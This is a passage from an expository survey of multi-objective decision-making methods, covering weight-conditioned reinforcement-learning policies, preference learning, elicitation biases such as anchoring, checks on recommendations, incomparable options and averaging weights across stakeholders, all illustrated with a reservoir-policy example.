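An answer is of little use during learning if the agent must train for days before its behaviour changes. One remedy is a weight-conditioned policy, a single neural network that takes both the state and the objective weights as input. During training, the weights vary at random. Afterwards, the authority can change the weight on power from 0.35 to 0.5, and the same network should switch from behaving like D to behaving like B.

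With linear weights, such a control makes the behaviour jump from D to B at 0.4 and then stay the same up to 2/3. At exactly 0.4, every mixture of B and D is equally good, so the target isn't well defined.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff function,

$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\left( \frac{w_i (I_i - V_i)}{\tau} \right),$$

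where $\mathbf{I}$ is an ideal point and a small $\tau$ brings the function close to the ordinary Tchebycheff one. They prove that, when randomised policies are allowed and the numbers of states and actions are finite, each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector. Small changes in the weights change that vector only slightly, provided no weight gets too close to zero, and some set of weights reaches every point on the front. On the reservoir, with (10, 9) as the ideal point and hardly any smoothing, a weight of 0.5 gives an average of (6.8, 5.8) and a weight of 0.4 gives (6, 6.3).

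These weights are not exchange rates, though. An authority with linear utility and a weight of 0.6 on power is best off with B. If an engineer entered 0.6 as the Tchebycheff weight, the authority would get about (7.5, 5.3), which is worth 0.15 less to it than B. Anyone eliciting the weights therefore has to base the questions on the same function that the policy uses.

The proof applies to small problems that a computer can solve exactly. It doesn't cover the neural-network version, which is only based on the same idea. On eight standard tasks with a limited choice of actions, the neural-network version had the best average rank among six methods for hypervolume (1.75, with the next at 3.00). It led only slightly on expected utility, the average over many possible weights, with a rank of 3.12 against 3.38 and margins of error of about half a rank. Its main advantage seems to be that it covers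 more of the front.

An agent that trains one network for all weights can also reuse experience collected under other weights. Because it stores rewards as a vector, it can attach different weights to an old record and learn from it again. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) tested this on six simulated walking and swimming robots. After 300,000 steps, the method had raised hypervolume on five of them and expected utility on four. Expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613 for a humanoid robot, but hypervolume fell by almost a third for a running cheetah. With this method, an agent that asks questions can still learn from experience it collected before it received an answer.

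### What real people could tell a robot

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, tested the whole sequence with people. They trained a weight-conditioned policy for a robot that searches simulated houses for an object, with up to five objectives such as speed, exploration and safety. They then froze the policy and inferred weights from users' input for five scenarios, such as one in which the robot must not wake a sleeping child. They scored the inferred weights by their cosine similarity to weights set by experts, which is 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions.

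| What the user gave | Amount | Similarity to the experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 1 | 0.71 |
| Choices between two runs | 50 | 0.36 |
| Choices between two runs | 500 | 0.90 |
| Choices between two groups of two runs | 25 | 0.94 |
| Choices between two groups of five runs | 10 | 0.86 |
| A written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 1 | 0.61 at best |

With five objectives, equal weights have a similarity of at least 0.45 to any set of weights, so the robot would have done better by assuming equal weights than by asking for 50 ordinary choices. Runs made with the same weights differ by luck, so a user who sees one run from each of two sets can easily prefer the wrong set. Showing several runs for each set averages out some of the luck. Fifty choices between single runs, 25 between pairs and 10 between groups of five all require the user to watch 100 runs, but the groups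 of five gave much better weights.

People then compared a run made for a given scenario with a run made for a different one. They preferred the matching run 65% of the time with groups of two, 60% with written instructions and 55% with ordinary choices. Guessing would give 50%, so even with good weights, people often couldn't match the behaviour to its purpose.

### When the objectives themselves have to be learned

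All these methods assume that somebody can measure each objective, but objectives such as "drives comfortably" or "handles the cup gently" may have no formula. Another group of methods shows people short clips of behaviour, called segments, and learns the reward functions from their choices.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher two segments and a set of weights, and ask which segment is better under those weights. A neural network $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ learns to assign a reward vector to every step, so that

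$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_0 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t^i, a_t^i),$$

matches the answers. The agent trains a weight-conditioned policy on these learned rewards, collects more answers, and recalculates the rewards of its old experience each time the network improves.

Few people could say which of two clips is better "if comfort counts for 0.3". But Mu and colleagues also prove that questions with all the weight on one objective are enough to recover the whole Pareto front, including its non-convex parts. To answer such a question, a person only has to observe which clip is more comfortable, without weighing priorities. An expert can therefore judge comfort, while the decision maker decides how much it matters.

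Mu and colleagues tested the method on three small benchmark problems, an energy-storage task and a simulated motorway. A program answered all the questions, which covered 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights in each round of feedback. On most measures, the agent roughly matched one trained on the true rewards. It did better than that agent on the motorway and in expected utility on energy storage. The researchers think this is because preferences guide learning more flexibly. However, the program calculated its answers from the true rewards, so the answers contained no extra information. The comparison agent may instead have trained badly, and its performance on the motorway collapsed partway through training.

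*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers who disagree. One teacher might want a simulated cheetah to run fast, and another might want it to save energy. The agent learns a separate reward function for each teacher and trains a set of policies that trade them off. Pooling all the teachers' answers into a single reward function led to almost no progress on the four test tasks (a lunar lander, a hopping robot, the cheetah and a robot arm closing a drawer). LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. It had a clearly higher hypervolume on the hopping robot than PbMORL, which learns a vector reward from pooled answers, and a similar one on the other three tasks.

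The scoring favours LEMUR over methods that produce one policy, because each teacher's result comes from the policy in the set that suits that teacher best. This is fair if every user can have their own robot, but two ministries that share a dam can't each run their favourite policy, so somebody still has to choose one from the set.

The teachers were again programs. Each answered 3,900 questions by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on the cheetah. In a small additional test, members of the research team answered 200 questions each in under half an hour. The cheetah learned long, bounding strides from one teacher, a low crouch from the other, and something in between from both. At that pace of less than nine seconds per question, 3,900 answers would take up to ten hours, and one of Mu and colleagues' rounds of 3,000 would take up to seven and a half.

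| Method | What the person judges | Objectives | Tests | Number of answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUTS | Two estimated value vectors | Given | Bandits | Fewer per round as learning goes on | Simulated users |
| IMO3 | Whether one estimated value vector is acceptable | Given | Four one-step problems | 100 when the amount of data varied | Simulated designers |
| Promptable Behaviors | Runs of a robot, singly or in groups | Given | Indoor navigation | 2 to 500 | People |
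| Mu and colleagues | Two clips, under stated weights | Learned | Five control tasks | 3,000 per round | A program |
| LEMUR | Two clips, for each teacher | Learned | Four control tasks | 260 to 5,200 per teacher, or 200 with people | Programs, and members of the team |

### Whether to learn the whole set first

The alternative is to learn a full coverage set first and ask afterwards. The person then compares accurate scores, and later decision makers can use the same set. Promptable Behaviors is close to this approach. Its robot finished training before anyone stated a preference, and a network takes the place of a list of policies.

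How long learning takes depends on where the agent learns. Suppose the reservoir's scores vary from season to season with a standard deviation of 2 points. Estimating a policy's averages with a standard error of half a point takes 16 seasons, so learning about all five policies takes 80. If an authority with linear utility prefers A to D by a wide margin and says so early, the agent saves most of the seasons it would have spent on D. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's project on such methods, *Multi-Objective Decision Making with Guarantees*, likewise expects mixing learning with selection to help most when there is little computation time.

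With a fast and accurate simulator, 80 seasons take seconds, so the authority can wait for the finished set. Without one, it should probably answer a few questions early about policies whose estimated values are far apart, because an error of a point or two usually won't change a choice between (10, 1) and (2, 9). The close comparison between B and C can wait until the agent has run both long enough to estimate their values accurately.

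## Checking the answers and the recommendation

A planner can recommend the wrong policy because the decision maker answered badly, or because the planner fitted the wrong kind of utility function to good answers. Neither fault is visible in the result, since the planner still recommends one policy, often with a reassuringly small worst-case loss. A few extra questions can expose many of these faults, but a question that exposes one kind often misses another.

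### Slips and contradictions

People sometimes pick the option they like less. To estimate how often, the planner can ask some questions twice, well apart, with the two policies in swapped positions. If a person slips with probability $e$ each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

A slip rate of 10% gives 82% agreement between repeated answers, and 20% gives 68%. So if an authority gives the same answer to about four in five repeated questions, roughly one answer in ten is a slip, and even a perfect model of its preferences would predict only about 90% of its answers. Five repeated questions give only a rough estimate of the slip rate.

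Which answers flip also matters. An authority with a weight of 0.42 on power values B only 0.2 points above D, so it may well waver between them, but it loses only those 0.2 points if it picks D. If an authority that has favoured power in every other answer picks D over A, it has probably misread the chart or changed its mind, and the analyst should ask which happened.

Some contradictions involve several answers. No utility function can put A over B, B over D and D over A. A planner that cuts the set of weights after each answer would have no weights left, so the conflict is obvious. A planner that allows for errors would continue despite the conflict, so its designers should make it report such cycles. The authority can then rank all three policies together.

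Sometimes the software mistranslates a clear answer. *ParetoChat* describes a user who repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay in a real problem with 449 orders and 284 couriers. The language model turned the request into a weighted sum three times, and two of those attempts returned the same solution. It put delay strictly first only when the user named the method for doing so. The interface shows the weights it used, so users may catch such errors.

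### The first solution shown

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or option presented. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested for it on a problem with three objectives. When people used the Zionts-Wallenius procedure, which asks them to accept or refuse trades from the current solution, the starting solution influenced their final choice. It had no significant effect when they could search freely.

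One possible reason is that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose an authority has a weight of 0.6 on power but counts every loss one and a half times. From A, it can give up 2 points of power to gain 4 of irrigation. The gain is worth 1.6 but the loss feels like 1.8, so it stays at A. From B, the opposite trade offers a gain worth 1.2 for a loss that feels like 2.4, so it stays at B. With linear utility and correct answers, the procedure reaches the same policy from any start (apart from ties). An analyst can therefore check for this effect by running the procedure once from A and once from D. This authority would end at A the first time and at B the second. The analyst should then show it both policies without presenting either as the current one.

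Anchoring also affects answers to questions about numbers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked 320 people in six European countries to imagine renting a flat. Rent ran from €700 to €1,500 a month, and the commute from 5 to 20 kilometres. Participants named a midpoint for each. For rent, this was the figure at which a drop from €1,500 to the midpoint would be worth as much to them as a further drop from the midpoint to €700. Analysts use such midpoints to draw the utility curve for one objective.

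The questionnaire included two low suggested figures, two high ones, one of each, or none before people gave their midpoints. The table gives average midpoints on a scale from 0 (the lowest rent or shortest commute) to 1 (the highest or longest). The last column gives the overall value of a flat, calculated from each person's curves. The person had earlier adjusted this flat to be exactly as good as two others worth 0.5, so its value should also be 0.5.

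| Suggested figures | Midpoint for rent | Midpoint for commute | Value of the adjusted flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The difference between low and high suggestions was significant for both midpoints and for the value of the flat. For rent, the difference is about €56 on the full range, which is modest but enough to reverse a close decision.

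The usual procedure includes a consistency check, in which the decision maker judges whether the steps on either side of the midpoint are worth the same. Sun and colleagues point out that this check can't catch this bias, because the anchor moves all the points on the curve together. The answers are consistent with each other but still wrong. To find such a bias, the analyst has to repeat the questions from a different starting point.

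They recommend suggesting either no figure or one from each end. For rent, both remedies gave midpoints between the two extremes. For the commute, suggesting a figure from each end gave results as low as suggesting only low ones. Nobody knows the right midpoint for any participant, so the experiment shows that the starting figure affects the answers but not that the remedies make them accurate. Even without suggestions, the adjusted flat was significantly above 0.5, so some of the inconsistency has another cause.

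Swing weighting has an anchor too, since the first rating is always 100. *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (Rezaei, 2020) found anchoring bias in swing weighting among university students. The trade-off question about the reservoir is probably just as vulnerable. Suppose the authority's true preference is to give up 1.4 points of power for a point of irrigation, which makes B the best policy. If the analyst starts at 4 points and works down, the authority might settle on 1.6, and the planner would recommend D. Asking again from 0.2 upward would show that the answer isn't firm.

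The order of questions can matter even without an anchor, because people learn as they go. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, warn that the order in which people try methods affects the results. The two Amsterdam traffic experts both took longer with whichever format came first. A fair comparison therefore needs many people and different orders. Within one interview, an analyst can shuffle the questions and check at the end whether the early answers still hold.

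### Tiredness, and stopping at good enough

More objectives make each comparison harder. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), 32 people negotiated with an AI system over varying numbers of issues. With more issues, they reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in their strategy. A decision-support tool reduced the load. Negotiating is a different task from choosing a policy, but the burden of weighing several issues at once is similar.

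Some people can't manage the questions at all. Of the 404 people who completed Sun and colleagues' questionnaire, the team excluded 84, about one in five, who gave midpoints outside the permitted range or the same figure for all three points on a curve. The task was fairly short, taking the final sample 17 minutes on average, including a second experiment. A planner would have built a utility function from some of the excluded answers without reporting an error.

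The signs of fatigue are later answers that come faster, contradict earlier ones more often, or keep favouring the option on the left. The analyst can then stop for the day, or ask only about objectives that could still change the recommendation. Response times may also help the analyst infer preferences. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) proposes using them, together with attention, to supplement the answers.

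People also stop because they have found an acceptable solution, a behavior researchers call satisficing. Afsar and colleagues report that real users of interactive methods go through surprisingly few rounds. They suggest that trading along the front is stressful because people weigh gains and losses unequally.

An experiment in *ParetoChat* suggests that stopping early makes a decision maker less likely to find the best solution. The simulated decision maker, a language model, could request solutions up to 15 times. On problems with three objectives, it stopped after 7.5 requests on average and found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When instructed to use at least 15 rounds, it made 13.4 requests on average and found the best solution in 9 runs.

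The average loss fell too, from 4.2% of the distance between the best and worst solutions on the front to 1.7%. So the early stop usually missed the best solution but found a good one. A busy minister might reasonably accept a 4% loss to halve the number of rounds, but the minister doesn't know the loss. A fixed minimum number of rounds would annoy someone who has already found the best policy. A quicker safeguard is to show people one or two policies from unvisited regions before they stop. If they don't want any of these, they can stop with more confidence.

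### Good answers, wrong model

Now suppose an authority makes no mistakes. It needs irrigation of at least 6, because the orchards die below that level, and once that need is met it wants as much power as possible. Reservoir policies A and B fail the requirement. C and D meet it, and C gives more power than D, so C is the right choice.

A planner that assumes linear utility starts with its usual question, which is whether the authority prefers B or D. The authority chooses D because B would kill the orchards. Under linear utility, this choice implies a weight on power below 0.4, where D is always the best option, so the planner recommends D with a worst-case regret of zero and stops. The authority gets 2 points of power when it could have had 5.

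The planner's guarantee was valid only for linear utility, and the authority's one answer did not reveal that this assumption was false. Asking many more questions about A, B and D would not have revealed it either, because the authority would keep choosing D over A and B, as would someone with linear utility who cared mostly about irrigation.

Asking about C and D exposes the problem. The authority chooses C, which would require a weight above 5/11, and no weight is both above 5/11 and below 0.4. A planner that allows for errors might still treat the answer as a slip. With the logistic curve used earlier, an authority with a weight of 0.3 would choose C over D 30% of the time, but only 9% of the time twice in a row if the slips were independent. Repeating the question therefore helps the analyst distinguish a slip, which usually disappears, from a wrong model, which keeps producing the same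 conflict.

Once the decision maker has chosen C over both B and D, the analyst knows that irrigation of 6.5 is enough and 5 probably isn't. The answers don't locate the limit any more precisely. If the planner later finds a policy that scores (7, 5.8), the decision maker will have to say whether 5.8 is acceptable. The decision maker should also explain what happens just below the limit.

Coin tosses raise another question. A plan that runs B with a probability of 75% and D with a probability of 25% averages

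$$0.75 \times (8, 5) + 0.25 \times (2, 9) = (6.5, 6).$$

On average, this plan meets the requirement and gives more power than C. If utility depends on the average outcome (SER), it is the best plan available. But irrigation is 5 in three runs out of four, and if each run is a season, the orchards die the first season B is used. C is therefore best if utility depends on each single outcome (ESR).

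Comparing average scores can't settle this, so the analyst has to ask directly. Few people would understand a question about expected scalarised returns, but an authority can say whether it would accept irrigation of 5 in three seasons out of four in exchange for 9 in the fourth. It might say yes if farmers can store water from one season to the next.

### Five checks before accepting a recommendation

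1. Ask about limits. Does any objective have a level below which a policy is unacceptable, and does the limit apply to every run or only to the average?
2. Repeat a few questions later in the session, with the options swapped. If the answers matter a lot, start again on another day from a different policy.
3. Hold some answers back. The planner fits its model without them and then predicts them.
4. Offer a policy that the model rejects, preferably one that is on the Pareto front but never ranks first under the model.
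5. Vary the weights within the range that the answers allow, and see how often the recommendation changes and how much a wrong choice would cost.

Suppose the analyst forgot to ask about limits. The other four checks would give these results for the authority that needs irrigation of 6.

| Check | What the linear model predicts | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "B or D?" | D | D | Passes |
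| Hold back "A or D?" | D | D | Passes |
| Offer C against D | D | The authority chooses C | Fails |
| Vary the weight from 0 to 0.4 | D throughout | D throughout | Passes |

Only offering C reveals the mistake, and doing so takes one question. On a longer list, the analyst could offer the rejected policy that comes closest to being best under the model, or one that is best under a different kind of function, such as the Tchebycheff function.

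Held-out questions are more useful when they are difficult, because almost any model can predict that people will prefer a good policy to a terrible one, as the Instagram comparisons showed. The planner should hold back some close pairs and judge its predictions against the person's consistency. If someone slips on one answer in ten, predicting 85% of their answers is nearly as good as possible, but the same score would be a warning sign for someone who never contradicts themselves.

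In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues in effect ran a held-out test with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A robot had to cross a grid by a short and safe route while collecting packages. Each person stated their priorities in four ways: entering weights, rating the objectives, comparing pairs of objectives by name, and comparing pairs of routes. The researchers derived weights from each set of answers and combined those weights into a range for each objective.

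For each of three maps, participants then saw a route that fitted their ranges beside an arbitrary route that didn't, without knowing which was which. They preferred the fitted route 63% of the time (71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps), significantly more often than chance. They also rated the fitted routes as more accurate and satisfying. This success is modest, since the same figure would result if people had recognised the fitted route in about a quarter of cases and guessed in the rest. Either the weights were poor or people found the routes hard to judge, and the experiment can't separate the two. An analyst who saw such a result for one authority would have good reason to keep asking questions.

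### How often the recommendation changes

The authority rated the irrigation swing at between 40 and 80, which puts its weight on power between 0.56 and 0.71. If every weight in that range is equally likely, B is best in 70% of cases and A in 30%. Choosing B loses at most 0.29 points and choosing A at most 0.67, so B is the safer choice. The analyst should report both the percentages and the maximum losses, because a recommendation that changes often may still lose very few points when it is wrong. The percentages also depend on the assumed probabilities. If every rating from 40 to 80 were equally likely instead, B would be best in 75% of cases.

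Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, do this for the design of a tracked vehicle with six dimensions, such as the length of the frame. The four objectives are a short rear overhang, a short vehicle, a large area of track touching the ground, and a small turning circle. They drew 1,000 random sets of positive weights and found the best design for each.

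In one version of the problem, every objective is a linear function of the dimensions, so the 1,000 draws produced only five designs. These were best in 50.5%, 18.6%, 16.1%, 12.1% and 2.7% of the draws. The frame was 34 inches long in three of the designs and 132 inches long in the other two, which together accounted for 18.8% of the draws. In another version, with a different steering system, the turning circle is a curved function, and the best design changes gradually with the weights.

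The team rescaled the dimensions to make them comparable, then measured the spread of the chosen designs with the Fréchet variance, which here is the average squared distance between the designs and their mean. It is zero if every set of weights leads to the same design.

| Assumed weights | Spread, linear version | Spread, curved version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on average | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Equal on average, less uncertain | 0.13 | 0.03 |
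| Equal on average, more uncertain | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Contact area three times as important | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Turning circle three times as important | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues suggest asking more questions if the spread is wide, but expect little benefit from them if it is narrow. Reducing the variance of the weights to a fifth of the baseline, as in the "less uncertain" row of the table, almost removes the spread in the curved version but only halves it in the linear one. This is because in the linear version a larger contact area always means a proportionally larger turning circle, so the design can flip when the weight on one overtakes the weight on the other. When those two weights are equal on average, even a little uncertainty leaves the choice open. An analyst should therefore ask which of the two matters more before trying to measure all four weights precisely.

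But a narrow spread doesn't show that the recommendation is sensible. Putting the most frequent design's dimensions into the study's formula gives a contact area of zero. The most stable result in the table, the 0.01, almost certainly comes from the same design. The problem only required that the area not be negative, so optimizing the weighted sum reduced it to zero in exchange for a smaller turning circle. Presumably no buyer wants a vehicle whose tracks don't touch the ground. As with the orchards, somebody needed to state a minimum, and varying the weights would not have revealed it.

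The weights in this study came from an assumed distribution. A team that has held interviews can instead draw weights from the distribution its planner learned from the answers, and show the decision maker the result. Participants in the robot study compared a single route with a plan that left open several moves compatible with their weights. They found the open plan more informative 71% of the time but did not significantly prefer it, so a range of moves may work better as an explanation than as the recommendation.

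### What simulated decision makers can and can't show

Afsar and colleagues surveyed 45 papers with 48 experiments on interactive methods. Half the experiments tested a single method. Most of the experiments from the previous twenty years involved no real decision makers, so they added some older ones that did.

Besides calculating regret, researchers can use simulation to test every method on the same simulated person, who won't learn from one method to the next. They can also add errors at a known rate, or give the simulated person a kind of utility that the planner wasn't designed for, as Ungredda and colleagues did. If a method fails in these tests, it will probably fail with people too.

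Success in simulation is weaker evidence that a method will work with people. A utility function picks the better of two policies without effort, however many objectives they have. Afsar and colleagues note that it doesn't reproduce anchoring or other biases, or the way people change their preferences as they learn. Some researchers have built artificial decision makers to test methods in which people state what they want or what they would give up. One design has a fixed core of preferences and a second part that reacts to the current situation. Another narrows its range of interest over time to imitate learning. These programs reproduce only the kinds of behaviour their designers thought of.

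A language model is more flexible, since it can read a user guide, make requests in words and decide when to stop. But a person may stop for reasons the model doesn't have, such as being late for a meeting. *ParetoChat* still uses a formula to set the model's preferences, and describes these formulas as benchmarking devices that leave out much of what makes a person accept a solution.

Studies with people are often small. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), 8 of 12 participants preferred giving instructions in ordinary language to using the alternative interface. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time. In *An experimental evaluation of interactive MCDM methods and the decision making process*, 24 management students solved two problems and compared three methods, and their preferences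 among the methods varied significantly. Earlier studies listed in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* range from 18 graduate students comparing cars to 200 students evaluating nuclear waste sites. Another of the listed studies used 115 people who choose validators for the Polkadot blockchain in practice. Afsar and colleagues accept students as decision makers only if the problem makes them genuinely responsible for the result.

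Experiments with people also have no true utility function to score against. Some researchers give participants a preference to act on, as in the job-offer study. Others look for contradictions, as Sun and colleagues did, or ask people to choose between the recommendation and an alternative. If the alternative is strong, a blind choice comes closest to showing what a planner needs to know. The alternative in the robot study was a route that didn't fit the person's weights. A harder test would use the best policy found by a rival method, or the one the person would have picked from a plain table.

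## When there is no single fixed utility function

Repeating questions and testing the model on held-out answers can reveal mistaken answers or a poor fit, but these checks help only if the decision maker has a single, fixed utility function. A decision maker may be unable to rank two policies, may be a group whose members disagree, or may change priorities after choosing.

### Options that nobody can rank

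Suppose the authority has studied B (8, 5) and D (2, 9) carefully and prefers neither. An analyst might record a tie and conclude that the weight on power is exactly 0.4. The analyst can test for a tie by offering a slightly better version of B that scores (8.2, 5). If B and D were equally good, the authority would prefer the improved B to D. If it still has no preference between them, the original B and D were not equally good.

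The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes two options as incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. Standard decision theory rules this out with the completeness axiom, which holds that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student choosing between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war would not have settled the matter for him. Philosophers call checking for this the small-improvement test.

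Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since "better than" may have no sharp boundary here. For an analyst, that dispute matters less than whether the person has finished thinking. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, distinguishes people who have not yet compared two options from people who deny that the options can be compared. More time or a clearer chart may help the first group, but pressing the second group to choose produces an arbitrary answer.

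We can model such a person with a range of acceptable weights. Suppose the authority considers every weight on power from 0.35 to 0.5 reasonable, and prefers one policy to another only if it scores higher at all of them. It then prefers B to A, C and E. It prefers neither B nor D to the other, because D is 0.5 points ahead at one end of the range and B is 1 point ahead at the other. Raising B's power score to 8.2 doesn't change this, but raising it to 10 puts B ahead at every weight in the range.

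A planner halfway through an ordinary interview could have the same range of weights. It would recommend B, with a worst-case loss of 0.5, which it could reduce by asking more questions. But if the authority accepts the whole range, there is no true weight to discover, and nobody would incur the 0.5 loss.

The authority still has to run the dam. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, summarise his advice as choosing a maximal option, meaning one that no other available option beats. Here, B and D are both maximal, so the authority can reasonably pick either, but it has no grounds for calling its pick the best.

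### Can planning software recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot tell hard choices from easy ones. A weighted sum always produces a winner or an exact tie, and a Pareto front mixes pairs that are hard to rank with pairs that are easy. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be Pareto-optimal, though nobody would find that choice hard.

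The lack of a single fixed utility function causes problems when software learns from choices. Someone who picks B over D may already prefer B, may have picked at random, or may have formed a preference while thinking about the question. The choice looks the same in all three cases, so a planner that assumes a fixed weight will infer each time that the weight is above 0.4.

Wang sketches a remedy in which an agent holds several weighted sums, each with slightly different but acceptable weights, and has a preference only when they all agree. The authority's range of weights follows the same rule. Wang has not built such an agent, but the idea suggests that the problem lies in how designers use optimisation rather than in a fixed limit. Minimax-regret planners already keep a set of weights, and their designers could make them report disagreement within it. Someone would still have to tell the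 software whether the range reflects missing information or the authority's settled view.

Wang also claims that an agent could not resolve a hard choice even if it recognised one. People sometimes deliberate until they form a preference, changing their own priorities in the process. No known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way, so it could only pick arbitrarily. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that a machine stop and wait for a person in such cases. Wang replies that this often defeats the purpose of the machine, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. An agent that could revise its own objectives might be harder to control and explain, so Wang leaves open whether anyone should build one.

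Waiting for a person to decide is not much of a problem when an authority is choosing a policy for a dam, because it makes that choice once and may have months to think. Waiting is a bigger problem during execution. A controller that has to open the gates during a flood can't wait for the authority to decide, so the authority should look at how each policy handles floods before it chooses one.

### Accepting "I can't compare them" as an answer

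Most elicitation methods either force a choice or discard the question. Drago and colleagues review evidence that this wastes information. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. Costa-Gomes and co-authors found in 2022 that people allowed to defer chose more consistently than people forced to choose.

If the planner already scores each objective, the extra answer is easy to use. If an authority has linear trade-offs and can't compare B and D, it must accept some weights below 0.4 and some above. If it prefers B to A, all its acceptable weights are below 2/3.

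Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, design interviews that allow this answer. They also want to measure how strong each preference is, but asking directly takes too many questions. With ten possible outcomes, a person would have to answer 45 questions to compare every pair and 4,950 to compare the strengths of preference. The interviewer therefore either times each answer, assuming that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, or asks the person to label the preference's strength. Under certain conditions, the interviewer can find the best decision before learning all of the person's preferences.

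Drago and colleagues study the harder case in which nobody has defined the objectives and the software is given only their number. A person watches two runs and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. A single reward cannot represent the fourth answer, because two numbers can always be compared. Earlier theorists had shown that a vector of utilities can represent such preferences, with one option preferred only if it is better on every component. Drago and colleagues build on that result and prove what software can learn from the answers.

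They first show that learning is harder than with ordinary comparisons. A sensible model should make "incomparable" the most likely answer when two runs conflict strongly, and "equal" the most likely when they score the same. They prove that with two or more objectives, no such model has a convex loss function (the measure of misfit the software minimises). The software can therefore get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In their error bound, the penalty for getting stuck grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids the problem.

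They then propose a specific model and show what even unlimited answers would leave unsettled.

| Number of objectives | What the answers determine | Policies found with the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The sum of the objectives, and each objective except for its name and how strongly the two conflict | All Pareto-optimal, but possibly only part of the front |
| Three | The sum, while infinitely many sets of separate objectives fit equally well | Pareto-optimal for nearly equal weights, approximately so for others |

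The guarantees for policies that depart far from equal weights become empty with more than three objectives. In a small demonstration, a simulated person compared 5,000 pairs of runs on a five-by-five grid. With two objectives, the software recovered both rewards well. With three, it wrongly included part of the penalty for going near obstacles in the rewards for reaching a target and for reaching the top row.

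These answers can show that goals conflict without identifying the goals, which is a good reason to define and measure power and irrigation separately before asking anyone to compare policies.

### Does every choice maximise something?

A sceptic could reply that the authority eventually picks a policy, and that some function describes that choice. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, makes a similar point about software, asking whether combining several objectives with a formula is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective.

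For a single choice, the reply is correct but uninformative. An engineer can write a utility function that fits the choice only after the authority has made it, as with the reward that made C optimal, and could write one for D as easily as for B.

The reply is more informative if it means that one fixed function fits a whole series of choices, but then it can be false. Suppose the authority picks D over B this year, and next year picks B over an improved D that scores (2.2, 9). Both choices are reasonable for someone who can't rank B against either version of D. But a function that fits both would have to rank D at least as high as B, and B at least as high as the improved D. It would therefore rank D at least as high as a policy with more power and the same irrigation.

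Such an authority can protect itself from exploitation without a complete ranking. It only has to keep a record of what it has given up and refuse anything clearly worse. Otherwise, as the sceptic can point out, someone could persuade it to exchange the improved D for B, then B for the original D, leaving it with less power and nothing in return.

The same commenter adds that keeping the scores separate still lets a person inspect them and change the formula while the system is running.

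### Averaging the weights of several people

Suppose two ministries share the dam. The energy ministry gives power a weight of 0.8 and the agriculture ministry gives it 0.2, so the average is 0.5.

| Policy | Value to energy | Value to agriculture | Value at the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| B | 7.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| C | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.75 |
| D | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

The average weight selects B, which neither ministry ranks first, and Agriculture prefers C to B. B may still be a sensible compromise. When both utilities are linear, the average weight selects the policy with the highest average utility, so no other policy could be better for both ministries.

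But ministries with different needs could have given the same answers. Suppose energy needs a power score of at least 9 to honour its contracts, and agriculture needs an irrigation score of at least 9 to save a crop. Energy still picks A and agriculture still picks D, so a planner that assumes linear utility could infer the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It would again recommend B, which now fails both ministries, whereas A or D would satisfy one. The analyst therefore has to ask each party about its limits before averaging.

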